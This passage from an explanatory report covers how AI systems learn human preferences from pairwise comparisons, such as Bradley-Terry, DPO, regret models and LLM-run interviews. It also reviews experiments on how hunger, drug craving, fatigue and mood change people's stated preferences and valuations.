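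They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. In the plain formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in rewards grows, but a person can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. With the random answers included, the probability of either choice stays between 5% and 95%, so one slip can't distort the rewards much. The assumed rate affects the result, and with 10% random answers, Ana's 62 choices out of 100 imply a difference of 0.55 instead of the plain formula's 0.49.

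The Bradley-Terry model is still the usual way to turn preferences into training signals for language models, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Many researchers now use AI models for some of the judging to save money.

A popular variant called direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines the reward of an answer as

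α · ln(new model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer),

where α is a constant, and puts this straight into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Raising the likelihood then trains the language model itself, making preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. The exact expression for the reward has a further term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels because only differences count.

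Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also do without a reward model, and their method includes almost the same calculation as Ana's example. They ask several evaluators to compare each pair of clips, then apply the inverse logistic function to the share who chose each clip. If the evaluators are different people, the result measures agreement within a group, not the strength of one person's preference.

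### Total reward or regret?

Lunch is a single outcome, but people who train robots compare stretches of behaviour, and researchers disagree about what they are judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, who had earlier developed TAMER with Stone, argued with his colleagues in 2022 that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall regret, and here it applies to one clip, not to a whole policy as in Regan and Boutilier's procedure. When actions have predictable results,

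regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could collect from that point on. The chance of choosing the first clip is then σ(regret of second clip − regret of first clip).

Suppose the robot that loses 1 point per step takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away from it in another. Each clip has a total of −2, so the total-reward model predicts an even split. But the robot is four steps further from the goal after the second clip than after the first, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first a regret of 0. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

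Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game. A van moved around a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hit a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, and some squares held coins or roadblocks. Participants recruited online learned these rules by playing practice rounds, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

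| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% each time | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the total reward model, but both leave most of the variation unexplained. The regret model's loss corresponds to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 57%, against 54% for total reward. A more direct test supports the main idea, because among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

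The researchers then computed reward functions from the answers and tested how well a van would drive using them. With about 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model was usually slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without those comparisons, it did worse than driving at random.

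The assumption that people add up rewards has worked well, even if they don't. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When people judge by regret, a program built on the assumption of total reward learns the negative of each action's regret. These numbers are not rewards, but a system that maximises them still behaves optimally, as long as the best action in every situation scores exactly zero. Small errors can break this condition. If the scores around a loop add up to more than zero, a robot can collect points forever by going round it. The paper also applies this to chatbots, whose developers usually treat each reply as a separate task. If a reply's score measures its shortfall from the best reply, including the effects on the rest of the conversation, picking the highest-scoring reply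 each time is the right policy.

The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes that people know what the best behaviour would be. The participants in the delivery game had at least learned the rules. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* describes someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot goes left. A program that uses the regret model with the correct rules, under which the left edge is a dead end, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

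The paper instead scores a clip by its total reward plus the reward the person expects to follow. The program learns the rewards and the expectations as separate functions, so it can attribute the person's liking for the left edge to a false belief. The paper proves that this recovers a correct reward function even when the beliefs are false, provided that the person's preferences between clips match their preferences between the futures they imagine. Assmus and colleagues use a similar score, but assume that people expect the robot to carry on as it has been doing, which takes less knowledge than working out the best behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead changes the training and the interface so that people answer as the model assumes.

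Kim and colleagues used regret to train language models. On a common test of chatbot answers, the larger of their two main models won about 55% of comparisons after training with regret and 33% after DPO, adjusted for answer length. However, KTO, a method that assumes people feel losses more than gains, did about as well as regret. The preferences were synthetic and AI models judged the results, so the experiment is better evidence of how to train a model than of how people judge.

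If people's expectations affect their comparisons, a passing state of mind could also change the computed rewards by changing those expectations. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge's preference between two unfinished attempts may reverse when the judge imagines a bad ending. A gloomy judge might imagine bad endings more often, and a program that assumed people compare the total reward in each clip would record the gloom as a dislike of whatever the clip showed.

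### Interviews by language models

A language model can write its own questions, so the person doesn't have to be given two ready-made options to compare. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. GPT-4 interviewed some of the 388 participants using one of three methods, which were asking about specific examples, asking yes-or-no questions and asking open questions. The other participants used simpler methods, such as writing a paragraph about what they wanted.

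The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. For articles, they also did significantly better than asking people to judge examples from a fixed collection, whether the examples were chosen at random or for variety. For the moral question, the interviews had no statistically significant advantage over the written paragraphs. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong. For example, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

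Later researchers tried to improve the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to ask broad questions before specific ones, and tested it on simulated users. Without such training, models can be bad at asking about preferences. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of attempts to do so led to a worse match with the user's preferences than a generic answer.

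Experiments with real people in 2026 found little benefit from tailoring the questions. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors for half an hour. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them follow-up questions based on their answers, and another 154 answered a fixed list. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would respond to advertisements. The tailored interviews produced longer and deeper answers, but the predictions were no better than those from the fixed list. Both sets of predictions were better than those based only on age, income and similar facts.

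Su and colleagues had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour, then asked the participants 25 questions about harder decisions, dilemmas with no correct answer. For the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, predictions were right 40.2% of the time with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Across all 46 people, predictions based on the full interview were right 40.0% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time, and a model given no information about the person was right 39.2% of the time.

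The sample is small, but the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points from the interview's main questions. An AI auditor found that for 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did raise the model's success at guessing people's personality types from 33% to 54%. They revealed what people were like, but not how they would choose between two things they cared about when these conflicted, which the weights in a reward function are meant to represent. Deng and colleagues found that predictions of people's ratings improved when the model also saw the person's response to one similar advertisement.

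## How much do hunger and craving change what people say they want?

The size of the shift that hunger causes in Ana's weights is made up, but psychologists have measured the shift in real people by asking them the same kind of question in different states. Much of this work is about hunger because researchers can cause it by withholding breakfast and end it with a meal.

People can often resist a weak visceral factor, but a strong one can push aside everything else they want.

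### The same people, hungry and fed

March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, invited 70 people to a laboratory in Hamburg twice, each time after a night without food. On one visit they drank a protein shake containing a quarter of their daily calories before they started, and on the other they got nothing. About half had the hungry visit first. Participants rated 66 foods for taste and health, then made 190 choices between pairs. Each food appeared as a photograph with its Nutri-Score, a colour-coded grade for nutrition. At the end of the visit they received one of the foods they had chosen, so they had a reason to choose honestly.

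The main analysis covered choices between a tastier food and a healthier one. A typical participant had about a 67% chance of choosing the tastier food when hungry and a 63% chance when fed. The p-value was 0.04, which is fairly weak evidence by itself. The effect was much stronger when March and Gluth classified the foods by calories, or by how much participants said they wanted them, instead of by taste.

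To find out what had changed, they fitted a drift diffusion model, which uses both the choice and the time it took. The model assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two foods, A and B, until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. In the simplest version, the evidence for A grows at an average rate of

d · [w · (T_A − T_B) + (1 − w) · (H_A − H_B)],

where T and H are the person's ratings for taste and health, and w is the weight on taste, as in Ana's reward function. The number d measures how strongly the difference in value drives the evidence compared with the noise. A low d makes choices more random, much as a low β does in the choice formula. Thresholds that are close together also make choices more random, because a little noise is enough to reach the wrong one.

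The estimated weight on taste was between 0.70 and 0.83 (midpoint about 0.76) when participants were fed, and between 0.79 and 0.92 (midpoint about 0.86) when they were hungry. March and Gluth found no credible change in d or in the distance between the thresholds.

The choices are hard to explain by a change in noise alone. When hungry, participants moved further from choosing each food half the time, whereas carelessness alone would have moved them closer. Greater consistency alone would have increased the influence of both taste and health, but health ratings helped to predict choices only when participants were fed.

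A rise of 0.1 is half the change in Ana's example, but it would still switch her from the salad to the burger. Somebody who already cared far more about taste would order the burger in both states. Only close decisions flip, which helps explain how a clear change in weights can go with a small change in choices.

*Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), an earlier experiment, also used pairwise comparisons. It asked hungry and fed people to choose between snacks that differed in taste, portion size and waiting time. According to March, Ting and colleagues (2026) in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, the hungry people had a stronger preference for large portions and immediate food, which also looks like a change of weights.

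### What hungry people look at

March and Gluth tracked participants' eyes as they chose between foods. People tended to choose the food they looked at longer. When hungry, they looked slightly longer at the tastier food, and they spent more of their time looking at the photographs and less looking at the Nutri-Scores.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, in this case attention. Hunger raised the log odds of a tasty choice by 0.27, of which 0.08 passed through attention. The remaining 0.19 was not statistically significant, and March and colleagues concluded in 2026 that attention fully explains the effect. That seems too strong, since 0.19 is more than two thirds of the total and the experiment may have been too small to confirm an effect of that size.

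Attention may also affect how much weight people give to health. The best-fitting version of the model multiplies that weight by a factor φ whenever the person is looking at a photograph instead of a Nutri-Score. At the midpoints of the ranges that March and colleagues report, φ was about 0.78 when participants were fed and 0.13 when they were hungry. While participants looked at a photograph, the effective weight on health was therefore about 0.19 (0.24 × 0.78) if they were fed and 0.02 (0.14 × 0.13) if they were hungry. Hungry people may have cared about health mainly while they were looking at the Nutri-Score, though the ranges for φ are wide.

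Participants knew whether they had drunk a shake, and this knowledge may have affected their choices. March and Gluth cite an experiment in which water labelled as reducing hunger made people want food less. Their model showed no initial leaning towards tasty foods, which is some evidence against such an effect, but they could not rule it out.

A bigger difficulty for elicitation is that a rich snack may really have been worth more to participants who had no shake. All participants expected their food at the end of the visit, when those without a shake would still be hungry. Questions about food for later avoid this problem.

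### Predicting what we will want

People who choose food for later have to predict their own tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias. Let u(c, s) be the utility of having c in state s. A person now in state s′ predicts it as

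ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′),

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the prediction is correct, and at α = 1 the person expects to want exactly what they want now.

Suppose Ana is hungry and orders tomorrow's lunch. Tomorrow she has a late breakfast meeting, so she won't be hungry at lunch, and the salad will be worth 6.5 to her and the burger 6.0. If α is 0.4, she predicts

- salad: 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 6.10
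- burger: 0.6 × 6.0 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 6.48

and orders the burger, which she will like less. Any α above about 0.23 leads to the same mistake.

On an ordinary day, Ana makes the opposite error. She has just eaten and is ordering for tomorrow, when she will be hungry. With the same α, she predicts 5.90 for the salad and 6.72 for the burger. She correctly ranks the burger higher but expects a difference of 0.82, when it will be 1.7. She would choose wrongly only if α were above 0.77.

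Psychologists call this difficulty a hot-cold empathy gap. A person is in a hot state when a visceral factor such as hunger is influencing them, and in a cold state otherwise. When Ana is hungry, she misjudges what she would want if she were full, and vice versa.

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that using a single value of α is too simple. A full person might predict hunger well while a hungry person predicts fullness badly, and someone may predict thirst well but a cocaine craving badly. The formula also defines true value by the person's state at the time of eating. This is reasonable for lunch, but it is harder to say whether a craving should count in the same way.

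### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later, either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. They made the choice at one of the same two times of day, which gave four groups of 50. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts and chocolate bars. The table shows the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

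| State when choosing | Hungry when the snack arrives | Fed when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Fed | 56% | 26% |

People's future state changed the share by 33 percentage points on average, so they did take it into account. But their current state also changed the share, by 19 points, even though it would not affect how hungry they were a week later.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that the groups that were in the same state both times predicted correctly. On that assumption, the table gives a rough value for α. Those groups' figures were 26% and 78%, a gap of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be fed were off by 16 points, so α is about 16/52, or 0.31. Fed people choosing for a hungry time were off by 22 points, which gives 0.42. These estimates are only a guide because they come from shares of people, not utilities, but both are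 high enough to make Ana order the wrong lunch before her breakfast meeting.

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even in the group that was fed both times, the unhealthy share rose from 26% to roughly 70%. Projection bias can't explain this rise, because these people were in the same state for both choices.

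Read and van Leeuwen explain it by the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. In their example, fruit brings a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, while chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose people count any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value. Someone choosing what to eat now values the fruit at 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate at 100 + 50 = 150. Someone choosing for next week halves everything, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100. An assistant that asks Ana about next week may therefore get a different answer from one that asks as the food arrives, even if she is equally hungry both times.

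Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day rather than asking about it, and people may also be more tired in the late afternoon, so hunger may not explain the whole effect. The 19-point estimate is also imprecise. With 50 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 32 points, and the lower end is close to the difference in Hamburg.

### Paying for cheese and for drugs

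de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, used the same four combinations of present and future hunger, but measured them in money. In Zaragoza, 89 shoppers bid for four kinds of sheep's cheese in an auction held before lunch. The organisers drew a number n at random and set the price at the nth-highest bid, so people did best by bidding what the cheese was worth to them. After three rounds, the shoppers ate until they were full and then bid in three more. One group knew that the cheese would arrive the next day at one o'clock, before lunch, and the other that it would arrive at three, after lunch.

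For cheese that would arrive after lunch, people bid an average of €1.15 per 100 grams when hungry and €1.00 when full. For cheese that would arrive before lunch, they bid €1.29 when hungry and €1.22 when full. Hunger at the time of bidding added 11 cents on average.

Practice probably explains some of this. The hungry rounds always came first, and bids fell by about 7 cents between the first round and the second, before anyone had eaten. It is fairer to compare the last round before the meal with the first one after it, when bids fell by roughly 10 cents for the after-lunch cheese and 5 cents for the other. The delivery time also controls hunger only loosely, since someone who receives cheese at three o'clock can keep it for supper.

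This partially replicates the Amsterdam result, with a different food and a direct check that people were hungry. de-Magistris and Gracia describe two other experiments with similar results. Bidders in an auction of ham and cheese sandwiches also showed projection bias. Hungry grocery shoppers kept more closely to their lists if someone gave them a little food at the entrance.

Craving for a drug can have a much larger effect. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues with 13 heroin users who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute drug. Over eight weeks, the participants made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose to be taken five days later, when their regular dose would be overdue. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $60 when they chose just before a regular dose, while craving, and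 $35 when they chose just after one.

The participants' state when answering raised the price they put on the extra dose by 71%, compared with 15% for the after-lunch cheese. It should have made no difference, because they knew they would be craving when the dose came. When they were craving and could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75. If that is close to what a dose is worth during a craving, people who had just taken one undervalued it by about half. Thirteen people are too few for a precise estimate, and craving often comes with low mood, which may also affect prices.

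### Do the effects reach other choices?

On the same visits, the 70 people in Hamburg made two other sets of choices, which March and colleagues reported in 2026. In one task, participants chose between a smaller book voucher soon and a larger one up to six months later. In the other, they divided money between themselves and a charity. March and colleagues expected hunger to make people more impatient and more selfish, but found no significant effect on either. The later paper also reports a food result, but this is not a replication because the two papers share a sample and a preregistration.

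They conclude that hunger affects only decisions about food, but their data don't rule out effects on other decisions. In log odds, the estimated effect of hunger was 0.198 for tasty choices and 0.188 for impatient ones, but the estimate for impatience was less precise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.47, which includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the one on food. The estimate for selfishness is even less precise.

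Other measurements support their conclusion better. Hunger did not change how long people looked at the sooner voucher or at the selfish option, and the model showed no credible change in the weights on delay or on the participant's own money. The one difference it showed in the voucher task was that participants' initial leaning towards the larger, later voucher was a little weaker when they were hungry.

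*Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry*, participants came either after a ten-hour fast or within two hours of eating, and answered questions such as whether they would take five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours. Hungry people were less willing to wait, even for rewards that could not relieve their hunger, though the effect on these was smaller than the effect on food.

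March and colleagues suggest they might have missed such an effect because a protein shake may work differently from a meal rich in carbohydrates, or because book vouchers may not have been tempting enough. Among the experiments they review, some found hungry people more selfish or less patient, one found them more patient, and several found no difference. A set of five studies found hungry people slightly more selfish when they alone decided how to divide something, but not when the outcome also depended on the other person.

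Craving a particular snack also raises what people will pay for other snacks, especially those they find similar. The effect of hunger may likewise be smaller for things that are less like food. Ana's assistant should therefore expect hunger to change her answers about lunch enough to reverse the close ones. Hunger probably has little or no effect on her answers about savings or donations, but the experiments haven't yet ruled out an effect as large as the one on food.

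## Do tiredness and mood change people's judgements?

Hunger is a desire for food, so it makes sense that it mostly affects choices about food. Tiredness and low mood aren't directed at anything in particular, and many people assume that they affect judgements of every kind. Two famous findings that support this assumption look weaker now than when they were first published: that judges refuse parole more often as a session wears on, and that people rate their lives as worse when it rains.

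### Three ways an answer can change

Suppose Ana answers her assistant's questions at the end of a long day. She might answer more randomly, or she might consider fewer things, for example by judging meals on taste alone because thinking about health takes effort. Or she might really want something different. The table shows how often she would choose the salad over the burger in each case, and what weight on taste the assistant would compute if it assumed she was answering as usual.

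| Ana's condition | Chooses the salad | Computed weight on taste |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 62% | 0.50 |
| Answers more randomly (β falls from 1 to 0.5) | 56% | 0.52 |
| Considers only taste | 1% | 1.00 |
| Really gives taste a weight of 0.7 | 15% | 0.70 |

Random answers move Ana's choices towards an even split but not past it. When she considers only taste, the computed weight changes much more, even though she still cares about health and would say so if someone mentioned it. The assistant can't tell from her choices alone whether she forgot about health or now gives it less weight. If she forgot about health in about three-quarters of her answers, she would choose the salad 15% of the time, just as she would if her weight on taste had risen to 0.7. The assistant could find out which it was by reminding her about health and asking again.

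### The parole judges

In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent roughly six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each break, but the rate fell to almost zero by the end of each session.

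Danziger and colleagues suggest that making decisions tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving things as they are by refusing parole. Rejections did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for approvals, and the written verdicts were about half as long. If so, the judges considered less, but their views about who deserved parole stayed the same. Randomness alone can't explain the pattern, because it would push approvals towards half, and they fell far below that. But nobody measured how tired the judges were, and a meal break also changes hunger and mood.

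Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon objected that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether this control made the decline smaller.

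Glöckner thought the effect was suspiciously large. Psychologists often measure effects by d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and call 0.8 large. The fall in approvals is equivalent to a d of 1.96. He showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce much of this fall. Approvals take longer than rejections, and a judge who wants to eat at one o'clock will avoid starting a long case at five to one. In the simulation, 46% of the cases that would end in rejection could be finished in five minutes, but only 12% of those that would end in approval. Since 36% of all cases ended in approval, approvals would make up only about 13% of the cases short enough to finish in that time.

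This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take, though Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without such guesses, the simulated drop was only about 15 percentage points. That drop also depended on successive rulings being slightly alike and on leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. Glöckner acknowledges that his account does not easily explain why approvals were already so high first thing in the morning.

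Two of the original researchers returned to the question in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 804 rulings from the same setting and found that approvals fell from about 60% to 30% over a session. After they controlled for differences between cases, each step down the order lowered a prisoner's chance of approval by 1.4 percentage points. The decline appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. Early cases took no longer than late ones, contrary to what Glöckner's explanation predicts.

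A real decline therefore seems likely, though much smaller than the 2011 figures suggested. The evidence still comes from one setting and partly from the same researchers. The argument also depends on the order of cases being close to random, and the two papers differ on how that order was set. Danziger and colleagues say it followed the arrival of the prisoners' lawyers, while Meier and colleagues cite officials who said the prison service set it randomly.

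### Does self-control run out?

Danziger and colleagues based their explanation partly on research into ego depletion, the claim that self-control uses up a limited resource. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control and another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task, which also demands self-control. If the claim is right, the first group should do worse on it.

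Published experiments seemed to support this. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report that their earlier analysis of the literature found an average effect size of d = 0.62. Another analysis found signs of bias in the small studies, and correcting for it brought the effect close to zero.

Large replications agree with the corrected figure. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04, which could easily be chance. Dang (2016), in a commentary of the same name, objected that the first task may not have been demanding enough. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text, then had to resist that habit when the rules became more complicated. People in the replication followed the complicated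 rules without first forming the habit.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested the effect again in 36 laboratories, with 3,531 people and two procedures. They found a d of 0.06, which puts the average depleted person at about the 48th percentile of the control group. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.3. When they included the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that even this project doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

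An effect of 0.06 would be far too small to explain what happened in the parole hearings, although a morning of hearings is presumably more tiring than a laboratory task. These experiments also measured self-control rather than preferences, so even a large effect would have been only indirect evidence that tiredness changes what people want.

### Decisions late in a shift

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions makes later ones worse or less careful. It doesn't depend on ego depletion being real, since people may just become less willing to make an effort. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, more than half of them about healthcare. In the largest data set it describes, of 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts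 in a day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites earlier findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on, perhaps because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

However, patients who come in late may differ from those who come in early, and a busy day for analysts may also be a day when companies are hard to forecast. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied a Swedish telephone service on which nurses rate how urgently callers need care, and they fixed their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. For part of each afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and calls go to them more or less at random. The nurses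 finishing their shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with about half an hour and four calls for those who had just started.

Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would be more cautious and give more urgent ratings. They also expected tired nurses to give their usual rating for a given kind of complaint more often, which would be a sign of less thought. Neither effect appeared. Tired nurses' ratings were only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval about 0 to 0.15), and their odds of giving their usual rating were 7% higher (interval from 6% lower to 20% higher). In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, the differences were small and in the opposite direction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

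In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening, probably because different people call in the evening, when many clinics are closed. If the researchers had looked only at the time of day, this rise would have seemed to show decision fatigue.

This is the best field evidence on decision fatigue, and it weighs heavily against a large general effect. It is less informative about random errors, because they would make a nurse's usual rating less common while shortcuts would make it more common, so the two could partly cancel out. The nurses also had software to guide them, and Andersson and colleagues inferred tiredness from hours worked without measuring it. Finally, the nurses were judging how urgent a patient's condition was, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether tiredness changes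 what people want for themselves.

Long questionnaires are closer to what Ana's assistant would do. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, varied where questions appeared. People answered late questions faster and more briefly, and their ratings varied less from one item to the next. If Ana gave every meal a 6 to get to the end, her assistant would conclude that she was indifferent between them. Similarly, Meier and colleagues cite a study in which voters were more likely to choose the status quo after making more decisions on the same ballot. Both patterns look like ways of saving effort, and could occur without any change in what people want.

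### Mental fatigue and risk

Researchers can deliberately tire people in a laboratory and then test their preferences. In *Effects of mental fatigue on risk preference and feedback processing*, Jia, Lin and Wang (2022) had 20 students spend an hour watching letters on a screen, pressing one button when an X followed an A and another button otherwise. Another 20 students skipped this task. Each student then placed 192 bets, choosing each time between a stake of 1 yuan and 5 yuan. The tired students chose the larger stake 44% of the time and the others 50%.

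This looks like a greater dislike of risk rather than extra randomness, which wouldn't move choices away from an even split. But the p-value was 0.046, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to 13 percentage points. The tired group may also have been bored, since the other students had nothing comparable to sit through. The experiment also doesn't show whether tired students wanted less risk or just gave the bets less thought.

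*Experimental study on the influence of mental fatigue on risk decision-making* (2022) reports the opposite: the more mentally tired a group of miners was, the more risks they took in a test. Both this study and Jia's experiment had small samples, and together they give little reason to expect tiredness to make people take either more or fewer risks.

*Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) came closest to separating the three effects. Students in Singapore chose between sure amounts of money and gambles, then did the same task again about an hour or more later. In between, 47 worked on a tiring memory task and 25 watched nature films or cartoons.

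Tiredness did not significantly change people's average attitude to risk. The researchers had also expected tired people to rely more on the chance of winning, which a pie chart showed at a glance, and less on the expected payoff, which they had to calculate. This would have been a clear case of tired people considering less, but the researchers found no significant change in this either.

The first set of answers predicted the second less well in the tired group than in the rested group. For gambles with possible gains, the correlation between people's first and second risk measurements was 0.94 in the rested group and 0.56 in the tired group. The correlation was lower in the tired group on all ten measures the researchers calculated, and significantly lower on five.

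Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern very well. If tired people had chosen more randomly from one gamble to the next, their choices should have become harder to predict from the odds and payoffs, and there was no significant sign of this. Perhaps tiredness made some people bolder and others more cautious, and the changes cancelled out in the average. That would be harder for Ana's assistant to handle than carelessness, because her tired answers could be consistent with each other and still differ from her rested ones. But the result needs repeating, because Mullette-Gillman and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and the comparison for risky gains included just 14 rested people.

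### Weather and life satisfaction

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore argue that a question about one's whole life is hard, so people partly answer it by checking how they feel. Once they can blame the feeling on the rain, they stop treating it as evidence about their lives.

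On this account, the rain affected a shortcut that people used instead of thinking about their work, health and family, but didn't change what they wanted from life. A simple reminder removed the effect, which supports this account, since a real change in wants should have persisted after the reminder.

The experiment involved fewer than 100 people, and later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared weather records with survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. This doesn't rule out an effect of mood, because ordinary weather may hardly change people's moods. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) tested mood more directly in nine studies, and the effects were mostly small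 or absent.

Mood may have more influence on other judgements. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly on hot days and after their college football team lost. These rulings don't show whether the judges wanted more punishment or gave the cases less thought.

### Disgust, sadness and prices

An experiment on prices gives better evidence that a feeling can change what people want. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) showed people a disgusting, sad or neutral film clip and then asked them to value a set of highlighter pens. Some people owned the pens and named a selling price. Others said how much money they would want instead of receiving the pens.

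Disgust lowered both the price at which people would sell the pens they had and the value that people without the pens put on getting them. Sadness lowered the selling price but raised the value of getting the pens. Lerner and colleagues suggest that disgusted people want to get rid of what they have and avoid getting anything new, while sad people want their circumstances to change. More random answers wouldn't explain why sadness moved the two values in opposite directions. Paying less attention to the pens' qualities wouldn't easily explain it either, since both groups were valuing the same pens.

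Cryder, Lerner and colleagues (2008), in *Misery Is Not Miserly*, also found that sad people would pay more for a water bottle. Their experiment had only a few dozen participants, and it didn't test selling or disgust, so the findings on those two have less support.

Whether such a change would mislead Ana's assistant depends on what it asks. If disgust lowered the value of every meal equally, it would change how she compares a meal with money or with no lunch, but not how she ranks the meals. Sadness could change her ranking if it made unfamiliar meals more attractive than her usual ones, but the experiments with pens and bottles didn't test this. In those experiments, people could also have the items straight away, while they were still sad or disgusted. As with hunger, an assistant that plans ahead needs to know whether the feeling also changes what people choose for next week, when it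 will probably have passed.

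## How consistent are the judgements used to train AI systems?

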